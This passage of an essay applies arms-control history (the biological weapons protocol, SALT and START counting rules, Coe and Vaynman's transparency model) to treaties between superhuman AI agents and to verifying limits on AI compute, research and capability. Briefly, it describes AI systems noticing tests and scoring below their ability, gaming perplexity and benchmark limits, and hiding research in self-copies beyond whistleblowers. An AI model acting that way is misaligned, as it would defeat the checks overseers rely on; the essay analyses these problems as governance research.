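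Mahley's speech, which appears in full in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), makes a serious technical argument against modelling the protocol on the regular inspections of the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, as many delegates did. The direct ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons only a limited number of recognisable plants make them, so an undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands, with frequent changes. Under the draft protocol, states would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If, to use invented figures, states declared one relevant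 site in ten and inspectors visited one declared site in ten, a given site would have a 1% chance of a visit. A cheat could reduce that chance further by using a site that did not have to be declared.

The other delegations had the same facts about fermenters, and most of them drew a different conclusion. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating governments had just supported the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. The United States had particular reasons to object. Mahley said it had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, and he feared for the secrets of that programme and of private firms. Vaynman and Volpe add that the biotechnology industry strongly opposed inspections, whereas officials had persuaded the chemical industry, which was older and had fewer secrets worth stealing, to accept them. Some other governments also obstructed the talks by demanding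 an end to separate export controls on biological goods, and defenders of the American decision have argued that the talks would have failed anyway because of such demands. At a review conference later that year, the United States was the only country in favour of ending the negotiating group's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association.

Technology made strong inspections expensive and weak ones uninformative. Washington judged that weak inspections were worse than none, but this was a minority view and didn't follow from the technology alone.

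Mahley complained that regular visits would require an organisation so large, and with such rare skills, that no delegation was willing to contemplate it. Superhuman agents that can copy a trained inspector would not have that difficulty, nor would they struggle to keep a list of 20,000 laboratories up to date. But Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would fail to produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, more and better inspectors would help less than one would hope. He stated this conclusion in his speech without the analysis behind it, so it is hard to know how far to trust it.

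CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification arrangements, although biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. In 2022, governments set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft's passages on verification mainly concern what future discussions might cover. The group works by consensus, and its next session, the last before its mandate runs out, is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

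President Trump proposed in September 2025 that an AI system verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as an abrupt change after decades of tepid American statements, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system could help the parties compare and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

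### What it is doing and what it could do

These cases mix two questions. The first is present use, meaning what a piece of equipment is doing now, such as what is growing in the fermenter today. The second is convertibility, meaning what its owner could use it for later, and how quickly.

Better inference helps a great deal in determining what equipment is being used for now, provided the inspector gets access. Suppose a vaccine plant declares ten batches a month but buys enough growth medium for fourteen. An agent could check the plant's explanation for the difference against its waste, electricity use, staffing and shipments. Human inspectors already make such checks, but slowly and at a few sites. An agent with enough copies could make them everywhere at once. Some cases would stay ambiguous, because one laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine in the same way that another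 grows it to test a weapon. But a programme large enough to threaten a well-defended rival would be hard to disguise as vaccine research at every stage.

Convertibility is different because even complete knowledge of the equipment would not resolve it. The same fermenter is suitable for both civilian and weapons production. An inspector who knew the position of every atom in the plant could work out exactly how long it would take to convert, but would still not know whether anyone was going to convert it.

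People have tolerated civilian equipment that could be converted to weapons where conversion is slow. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful nuclear programmes would be the closest to a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let those programmes continue under inspection. Inspections could give warning of conversion, though they could not make the plants less convertible. Warning is enough only if the other side can respond before conversion is complete. If conversion takes 60 days, inspectors notice after 10, and the other side needs 30 to prepare a response, there are 20 days to spare. If conversion takes only 15 days, the same response comes too late even when inspectors notice at once.

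Superhuman agents would presumably detect and respond faster than people do, but they would also convert civilian equipment into weapons faster, so the margin could grow or shrink. They might also find military uses that no human engineer would think of for civilian equipment, which would make more of the economy dual-use. A rival could try to list these uses in advance, but it couldn't be sure it had found every use the owner had.

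### Chips, factories, energy and research

The things that AI agents might most want to limit fit this description rather badly. Vaynman and Volpe code semiconductors, high-performance computers and electricity all as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They left these out of their test because none is a weapon in itself and because states had seen little benefit in limiting them. An inspector with access to a data centre might well establish what its chips are running today, but the owner can convert them just by loading another program. Inspecting a power station would reveal even less, since the same current can supply a hospital or a weapons laboratory. A factory full of general-purpose robots would be a harder case than the German lathes, because new instructions might be enough to change the product.

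Agents could try to do deliberately what happened to rockets by accident. They might agree to build chips that can run only certain programs, or factories that need months of retooling, so that conversion takes long enough to notice. Both sides would give up some flexibility, and each would have to trust that the other had not found a way round the restriction. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers limiting chips to approved AI models and notes that the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media and software, has worked poorly.

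Scher's main subject is research, which may be the hardest of the four to observe. He asks how governments could check one another's compliance with a ban on research that advances the most capable AI systems, whatever its exact scope, and lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Researchers need computing power to test most of their ideas, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. But Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. That is more than most consumers own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

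Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat who makes a discovery on a few hidden chips will eventually want to test it on many. Inspectors who review the training of AI systems on large declared clusters could detect secret research by looking for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would not work against a party that also had a large secret data centre, and Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

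Several of Scher's other mechanisms depend on human beings. He rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best ways to find a hidden project, and he also lists interviews, sting operations and lie detectors (though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening). Perhaps tens of thousands of people can currently advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. In what he calls a speculative estimate, Scher expects a ban to cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because people fear prison and disgrace. An AI agent that assigned the research to copies of itself might have no employee whose conscience would lead them to report it, and it's not clear what would replace prison as a deterrent. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, but also that monitoring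 them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people.

Even if inspectors found everything, they would still face the problem that general problem-solving ability is itself dual-use. An agent that can work out how a protein folds, how to run a power grid or how to find flaws in its own software has much of what it needs to design a pathogen or attack a rival's grid. Inspectors also cannot measure this ability reliably. Scher says that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities, and that some systems notice when someone is testing them. A high score proves that a system has the ability, but a system that has it may still score low if the test fails to bring it out.

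Knowledge is also harder to surrender than a weapon. A state can hand over a missile or saw it in half in front of witnesses, but an agent that hands over a discovery still has it, perhaps in many copies. Engineers can try to make an AI system "unlearn" a subject, but Scher reports that such methods are not yet robust. Even if they were, a sufficiently able agent might rediscover what it had forgotten.

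Vaynman and Volpe conclude that controls on military AI capabilities face insurmountable challenges, which seems too strong given how much Scher thinks inspectors could observe at declared sites. Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to limit behaviour, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did when it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. Others can observe an attack without examining the attacker's laboratories but, as Vaynman and Volpe say, they can respond only after the damage. Whether agents could accept that depends on whether they could survive a first attack.

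### Would it help to read the other agent's mind?

If inspecting a fermenter can't show how it will be used later, examining its owner might. AI agents run on software, so a rival with enough access and skill might be able to read an agent's intentions directly. A reliable reading would be very valuable. In 1972, for example, it would have corrected the United States' mistaken view of what the Soviet leadership wanted at the time.

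But an intention can be sincere and still depend on circumstances. An agent might intend to make vaccines and to convert its plant to weapons production only if it puts the chance of an attack on itself above 20%. Today it puts the chance at 5%, so a rival that reads its intentions correctly finds no plan to make weapons. The next year a third agent builds up its forces, the estimate rises to 30%, and the first agent converts the plant.

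The rival would do much better to read the agent's whole way of deciding, including the 20% threshold, than to read only its current plan. It would know what to avoid doing, and the two might agree to keep well away from the threshold. But the rival would still have to predict events outside the agent, such as what the third party will do, and it would face the difficulty of simulating a complex agent, which Clifton pointed out. The agent may also learn something or rewrite part of itself, and the rival's description of it would then be out of date. To rely on the reading for longer, the rival would need some assurance that the agent could not change in the relevant respects, and an agent can provide that only by binding itself.

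## Would agents still need counting rules?

Agents that can't be sure how a rival will decide next year can still agree to numerical limits on what it owns. To apply a limit of 1,000 warheads, for example, they must decide how many to count for a bomber whose weapons are in a bunker across the base. States answered such questions with counting rules, which often gave totals far from the real numbers. History News Network's *Arms Control May Be Different on Paper and on the Ground* calls the rules "quirky".

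### How three treaties counted

By the time of SALT II, in 1979, both superpowers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target. Satellites could not count the warheads, so negotiators counted launchers by type. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, if a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher regardless of what it held, except those used for testing and training.

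The 1991 START I treaty assigned each existing type of missile an agreed number of warheads, according to the text published by the U.S. Department of State. A new type was assigned the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. Inspectors had to be able to tell the types apart, so the treaty also required the launch canisters of different types to be distinguishable. Arms control specialist Steve Pifer, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that START I counted bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles as carrying fewer than they could, and other bombers as carrying one warhead each.

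The 2010 New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and came closer to counting actual warheads, at least for missiles. The two governments reported how many warheads their missiles actually carried, and inspectors could check the number on a particular missile (Anderson and McDonald 2017, *Deter and Downsize*). According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a US State Department fact sheet, a launcher counted as deployed only if it contained a missile, whereas START I had used the category "considered to contain". But every deployed bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry.

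The History News Network article describes an official photograph of a B-52 bomber with its full load of 14 cruise missiles and six bombs. The treaty counted those 20 weapons as one. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* gives the number of nuclear-capable B-52s at the time as 44. With full loads, they would carry 880 weapons. If the treaty had counted each weapon, its limit of 1,550 would have left room for 670 warheads on all other missiles and bombers. Because it counted the 880 as 44, it left room for 1,506, and the United States could have had 2,386 weapons in total.

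Bombers are the extreme case. Neither country kept them loaded in peacetime, so an exact count of the weapons on board would have been about zero, which would also have been misleading. A perfect observer could have reported both numbers, zero today and 20 if the crews had time to load, but could not have said which one the treaty should use.

### Building what the rule undercounts

A counting rule gives each party a reason to own more of whatever it undercounts. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and a launcher counted the same whether its missile had one warhead or many. Both sides could therefore add warheads within the limit by putting more on each missile, and they did. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the continuing growth in warheads as seriously undercutting the value of both SALT agreements. The United States had already tested multiple-warhead missiles before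 the talks opened in 1969, but the rule made them more attractive.

START I's rule for new missiles left a subtler loophole. A country could build a missile with room for ten warheads but test it with only six, and the missile would count as six. The drawback was that the country would be less confident that the missile worked with ten.

The bomber discount is defensible because undercounting bombers' warheads encourages countries to rely on bombers, which take hours to arrive and can be recalled, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. But the Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that New START had no separate limits for missiles and bombers. A country could use the room the discount left under the warhead limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles, the weapons the discount should have discouraged.

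### What a counting rule is for

Better sensing would remove some of the need for these rules, because they partly substitute for what a party can't see. Anderson and McDonald explain that Cold War negotiators assigned each launcher a default number of weapons because counting the actual ones would have required inspections neither side would then accept. By 2010, after a little over twenty years of on-site inspections, the two sides could accept counting the actual number of warheads on each missile. Counting every warhead, including those in storage, would be a much bigger step. *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013) proposes fixing a tag to each warhead that reports where it is and whether anyone has broken its seal. Inspectors would first have to establish that each tagged object was a warhead.

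Agents with access to each other's stores could presumably do that bookkeeping easily. They could then drop the rules that exist only because of poor information. They would still have to decide how many warheads to count for a missile that carries three today and could carry ten next week, which is again the problem of convertible equipment.

Counting rules also set an exchange rate between different kinds of forces. Suppose agent A has 600 warheads on missiles and 40 bombers, while agent B has 900 warheads on missiles and 10 bombers. If each bomber counts as ten warheads, both agents have 1,000. If each counts as one, A has 640 and B has 910. If each counts as 20, A has 1,400 and B has 1,100. Under a common ceiling of 900 counted warheads, a rate of one would let A add 260 to its count while B cut ten. A rate of 20 would make A cut 500 and B cut 200.

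A and B may agree on every fact about bombers and still want different rates. A bomber's worth to its owner may differ from the danger it poses to a rival, which depends, for example, on the rival's air defences, so no single rate is correct. Both would usually prefer any of a range of rates to having no treaty, much like Fearon's range of bargains, but each wants the end of the range that suits it. Excellent reasoning would help them find the range and avoid proposals outside it, but wouldn't determine where in the range they should settle.

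The New START negotiators faced both problems. The United States was reportedly ready to count the actual load of each bomber, but Russia objected to the openness this would require. That objection explains why they counted a fixed number of warheads per bomber, but not why the number was one, since counting ten per bomber would have required no extra inspections.

A numerical limit also makes a breach obvious to everyone. If the limit is 1,550 and inspectors find 1,600, nobody has to argue about whether that is a violation. SALT II's rule on encrypted telemetry set no numerical limit, and the two governments never agreed on what it allowed.

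Very capable agents could use a more complicated rule. A formula with 10,000 terms might be as easy for them to apply as a headcount is for people. But each agent, and any third party they expected to help punish a breach, would need to know that the others applied the formula the same way. Agents may also differ in ability. If the stronger one argues that its new device falls outside the rule, the weaker one may be unable to find the flaw in the argument, or even tell whether there is one. A crude count that the weaker agent can check for itself gives it some protection.

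### What happens to a cap on computing power

For agreements about AI, the nearest equivalent to counting launchers is counting the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Inspectors can estimate that number from the specialised chips used and how long they ran, but they can't easily measure how capable the model is or will become. Governments and companies have therefore discussed thresholds, such as 10²⁶ operations for a single model, above which extra rules would apply. A cap on computing power would set a maximum for the same count.

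The trouble is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*, by

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

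After two years at that rate, a developer that stayed exactly at the cap would get results that needed 36 times as much computation when the parties signed. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, that is a gain of about 0.6, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families give quite different values of *k*. Plausible yearly gains range from none to a factor of 50, which would compound to 2,500 over two years.

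The parties could lower the cap as training methods improve. Dividing 10²⁶ operations by six each year gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. But inspectors would soon struggle to find runs at the lowered cap, because smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day run takes about 32,000 chips at the original cap and about 900 at the cap two years later.

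Events in 2026 suggest this is already a practical problem. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that this was far less than outsiders had assumed, and that better methods had outpaced growth in computation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. One commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Computation still matters a great deal, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic called it an important foundation for AI research in the company's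 announcement.

People who agree on how much computation each model used could still disagree about where to set the threshold, because it also determines whose models are covered. Anthropic has supported lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so would have more models covered. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the lower threshold could burden small developers and help well-funded ones.

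### Limiting what a system can do

If computation is a poor guide to capability, agents might try to limit capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a step in this direction. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a floor. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They often report its logarithm, the pretraining loss.

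Unlike a cap on computation, a perplexity limit accounts for better pretraining methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who considered perplexity a better basis than computation for this reason. The difference could be large. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

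But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Kaplan uses OpenAI's models as an example. Faisal gives the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of a public index.

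| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would therefore push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. SALT I had much the same effect when it limited launchers but not warheads.

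Even the unit of measurement can favour one party. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second looks closer to the floor. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the floor in this way, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Competent agents would spot the error at once and measure loss per character instead.

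Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives every Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and the test rates the model as extremely weak. An auditor would catch this. But Larsen and colleagues also describe cases in which it may be unclear what counts as gaming, such as when a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once instead of just the next one. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance and the parties keep improving the standard.

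A broad set of tests would capture more than perplexity does, and Kaplan prefers a measure of this kind alongside others. Agents would then have to agree on which tests to include and how to weight them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. Under a cap, an agent that was good at coding would want fewer coding tests, so that it would reach the cap later. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one test into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. The agent could therefore lower its score less obviously by proposing to split the tests on which it was weak, supposedly to add detail.

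A capability score also sets a less precise limit than a count of chips. Ho and colleagues tried to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, which they defined as at least a doubling of its pace. In real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times in 2024, just short of their threshold. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Better statistics and more tests would reduce the errors, but an agent that faced punishment for crossing such a limit would still have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate, and its objection might be valid.

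### Could cleverer parties write a complete contract?

Many of these difficulties look like bad drafting, and superhuman agents should be very good at drafting. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every circumstance that could arise. No treaty comes close, partly because negotiators have limited time and imagination. Agents could do far better. Before signing, each could assign thousands of copies to look for designs that obeyed the draft while defeating its purpose. They could then revise the text until the copies found no more.

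This would deal with most foreseeable loopholes, including the missing letter Z. Agents could also plan for changes they expected at an unknown time. For example, a cap on computation could fall automatically as training became more efficient, without yearly renegotiation.

Better drafting would have improved past nuclear treaties less than one might expect, because people knew about their most famous loopholes. The United States had tested multiple warheads before the SALT I negotiations began, and it was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. Outside experts explained the effect of New START's bomber rule before the two presidents signed the treaty, so the negotiators almost certainly knew about it too. They left these gaps open because one side would have had to give up something it wanted to keep, or because the two sides could not agree on how to close them, and better drafting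 would not have solved either problem.

A contract's terms also have to depend on things that both parties can observe. Suppose a contract halves an agent's cap whenever the agent finds a training method that is twice as efficient. If the agent can keep the method secret, the clause only gives it a reason to do so. Even if the agents wrote down a response to every imaginable discovery, they would still need a way to find out which discoveries had been made.

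The agents also could not precisely ban weapons based on discoveries neither has imagined, because describing such a weapon precisely enough to ban it would take them much of the way to inventing it. A superhuman agent knows far more than people do, but in ten years it will know more still, and it can then study the finished treaty in light of the new science.

The agents could write a rule for weapons not yet invented, for example that any new weapon counts the same as an old one with equal effect. In principle this covers everything, but they would have to agree on what "equal effect" meant for each invention. That would bring back the argument over exchange rates between weapons, and the rule would no longer draw a clear line.

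The agents could instead forbid everything that the treaty does not expressly allow. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider such a rule for AI companies. They want a definition that experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. They note that the simplest definition would count everything a company does as work on capabilities. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining computation for safety research, but they would still rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Between rival agents, a blanket ban would close most loopholes, but each agent would need the other's permission to use any new invention, including a better battery or a cure for a crop disease, and the other could demand something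 in return every time.

Or the agents could leave gaps in the treaty and agree on who will fill them, such as a referee or a joint committee. This is probably the most realistic choice, and Larsen and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose amending a perplexity limit over time. The agents would have to agree on the referee and on what happens if one of them rejects a ruling. If they rely on a committee in which both must consent, they will in effect renegotiate after each important discovery, and the agent that made it may by then need the treaty much less.

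## Would agents let each other look?

Agents that can't observe enough of each other from outside could allow inspections from inside. States have usually refused such inspections, and not only when they were cheating.

A state that complies with an arms agreement can dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating by giving the rival enough access, so that fear can't fully explain arms races. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states withhold this access because it would also help the rival in a war. Their mathematical model of this trade-off between transparency and security assumes only that two parties can bargain, arm and fight, so it should apply to AI agents about as well as it does to governments.

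### A party that may arm and a party that watches

In the model, B may arm and A watches. In each period, they divide a stake worth 1. Payoffs shrink in value by a factor of δ with each period of delay, so the stakes from all periods are together worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

In each period, A first either takes a costly action against B or offers a division of the stake. The costly action can be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or A's own arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because they are all costly and preserve A's power relative to B's. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection starts a conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, B reveals it at once because it gains by showing its new strength. If the attempt fails, A may detect it, and B can try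 again.

The last column of this table gives invented numbers for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value now of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| *k* | Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | 0.05 |
| λ | Chance that B succeeds in that period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that fails, higher if B is open | (see below) |
| *W*ᴬ(closed), *W*ᴮ(closed) | Value of conflict to A and to B while B is closed to monitoring | 14 and 5 |
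| *W*ᴬ(open), *W*ᴮ(open) | The same while B is open | at least 14, at most 5 |
| *W*ᴬ(armed), *W*ᴮ(armed) | The same once B has armed | lower for A, 10 or 15 for B |
| *V*ᴬ, *V*ᴮ | What A and B can expect without a deal | 14 and 5 |
| *S* | The surplus from a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − *V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ | 1 |

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm. With these numbers, A starts a conflict rather than tolerate this, because waiting would leave it worse off. The two sides then get 14 and 5 out of a possible 20, and the conflict wastes the remaining 1. B stays closed so that A learns nothing useful for a fight. It has no need to hide that it is arming because, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, A already expects it to.

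Under a deal, B refrains from arming, A makes more generous offers in return, and the deal ends if A catches B cheating. For this to work, B must have more to lose by cheating than to gain. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ[*W*ᴮ(armed) − *V*ᴮ] − *k*

The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that B's attempt is discovered. The attempt is discovered if it succeeds (with probability λ), or if it fails and A detects it (with probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is what B expects to gain from arming, minus the cost of trying.

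Suppose arming would raise B's conflict value by 5, from 5 to 10. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.425, and the inequality holds if τ is at least about 0.39. If A can reach that level with its own satellites and spies, the two can make a deal without inspections. But if arming would raise B's value by 10, τ must be at least about 0.94, and A will probably need access.

Access gives each side a new way to profit from breaking the deal. A can use what it has learned to attack while B is still open. B can expel the inspectors and then arm without hiding it. A deal has to offer each side at least as much as its own best way out, which is possible only if the two together are worth no more than the whole stake. This is the security requirement:

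1 + δ*W*ᴬ(open) + δ[λ*W*ᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)*V*ᴮ] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 at the start is the current period's stake, which the parties divide before either can act. If B would gain 5 by arming, the inequality holds only if openness raises A's conflict value from 14 to no more than about 14.55. If B would gain 10, the limit is about 14.05. So when B has more to gain by arming, A needs to see more, but looking must add less to A's conflict value.

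The figure of 0.39 is slightly too low for a deal with inspections, because A can now punish B while B is open and therefore weaker. If openness moves 0.5 of conflict value from B to A, arming becomes more attractive to B by comparison, and the required detection probability rises to about 0.44. It rises far more when both sides can arm, as rival agents presumably could. The appendix extends the model to that case, where the same surplus has to deter both sides from cheating. If each would gain 5 by arming and the surplus is still 1, each has to detect the other's arming with a probability of about 0.88.

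### Why a deal would always exist if looking were harmless

If monitoring reveals whether B is arming and nothing else of military value, B loses nothing by opening up, so it can raise τ as far as A needs. Coe and Vaynman show that in that case some deal always exists, however tempting it is for B to arm.

This holds even if B can arm in a week while A needs a year to respond, because A would face that problem without a deal too. If A has perfect monitoring and B cheats, A knows immediately and responds no more slowly than it would have without the deal. Signing therefore doesn't worsen A's military position, and both sides save the cost of arming and responding for as long as the deal lasts.

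The proof assumes that periods are short, so that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. In the example, B has a 10% chance of arming within a single period, and if arming would gain it more than about 10.5, it will arm even if detection is certain. If A could react twice as fast, *k* and λ would both halve and the limit would rise to about 20. B could never gain that much, because the whole stake is worth 20 and B already has 5. Agents might be able to react much faster than governments.

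### How the trade-off worked between states

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the first, between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so navies could rely on spies and newspapers to detect one. Aircraft factories and conscripts were much harder to assess from outside. Britain and France both believed that the intrusive inspections of Germany after 1918 had worked, and France wanted similar inspections for everyone.

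Britain refused inspections, largely because it was weak. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little help it could give.

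The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are the most useful case, because the same two governments failed and then succeeded. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. It would have let Soviet inspectors into any American factory, including plants working on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

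In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled on a much narrower arrangement, in which American inspectors would watch the exit of one Soviet missile factory with an X-ray sensor. The sensor could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without revealing much else about either missile. The treaty went ahead even though everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

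The sensor wasn't the only change. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe, which he called "all that shame". The political members overruled him. Part of the trade-off had therefore been a mistake about how much harm inspections would do, or a cover for embarrassment, and better reasoners should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds and changed much else in Soviet policy, so we can't tell from this case how much the sensor achieved by itself.

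It is similarly unclear why the missile freeze of 1964 failed and the later SALT I agreement succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to satellites, but Vaynman, in later work with Volpe, attributes it mostly to changes in the rockets.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the obstructed visits were to places connected with Saddam's security. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded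 Saddam, so inspectors who investigated how it hid the programmes would also learn how it protected him.

Koblentz found no evidence for the popular alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons, and a good deal of evidence against it. A more serious objection is that Coe and Vaynman assume the United States acted largely to end Iraq's weapons programmes. Washington may have wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found, in which case no inspection scheme would have prevented the war.

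American officials took Saddam Hussein's refusals to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of guilt. A better reasoner would have noticed that he had good reason to refuse even if he was innocent, but would still not have known whether he was guilty. This counts against Morić and Korda's view that a refusal to cooperate is better evidence of cheating than most of what inspectors find.

Iran's refusal of inspections is ambiguous in the same way. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites since the United States and Israel attacked them in June 2025. *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* (Slavin) describes an Iranian law that freezes access and data sharing until the country receives security guarantees. Given the security requirement, we would expect this from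 a state whose enemies have bombed it and might do so again, but a state hiding a weapons programme could also cite fear of attack.

### What a superhuman inspector would take home

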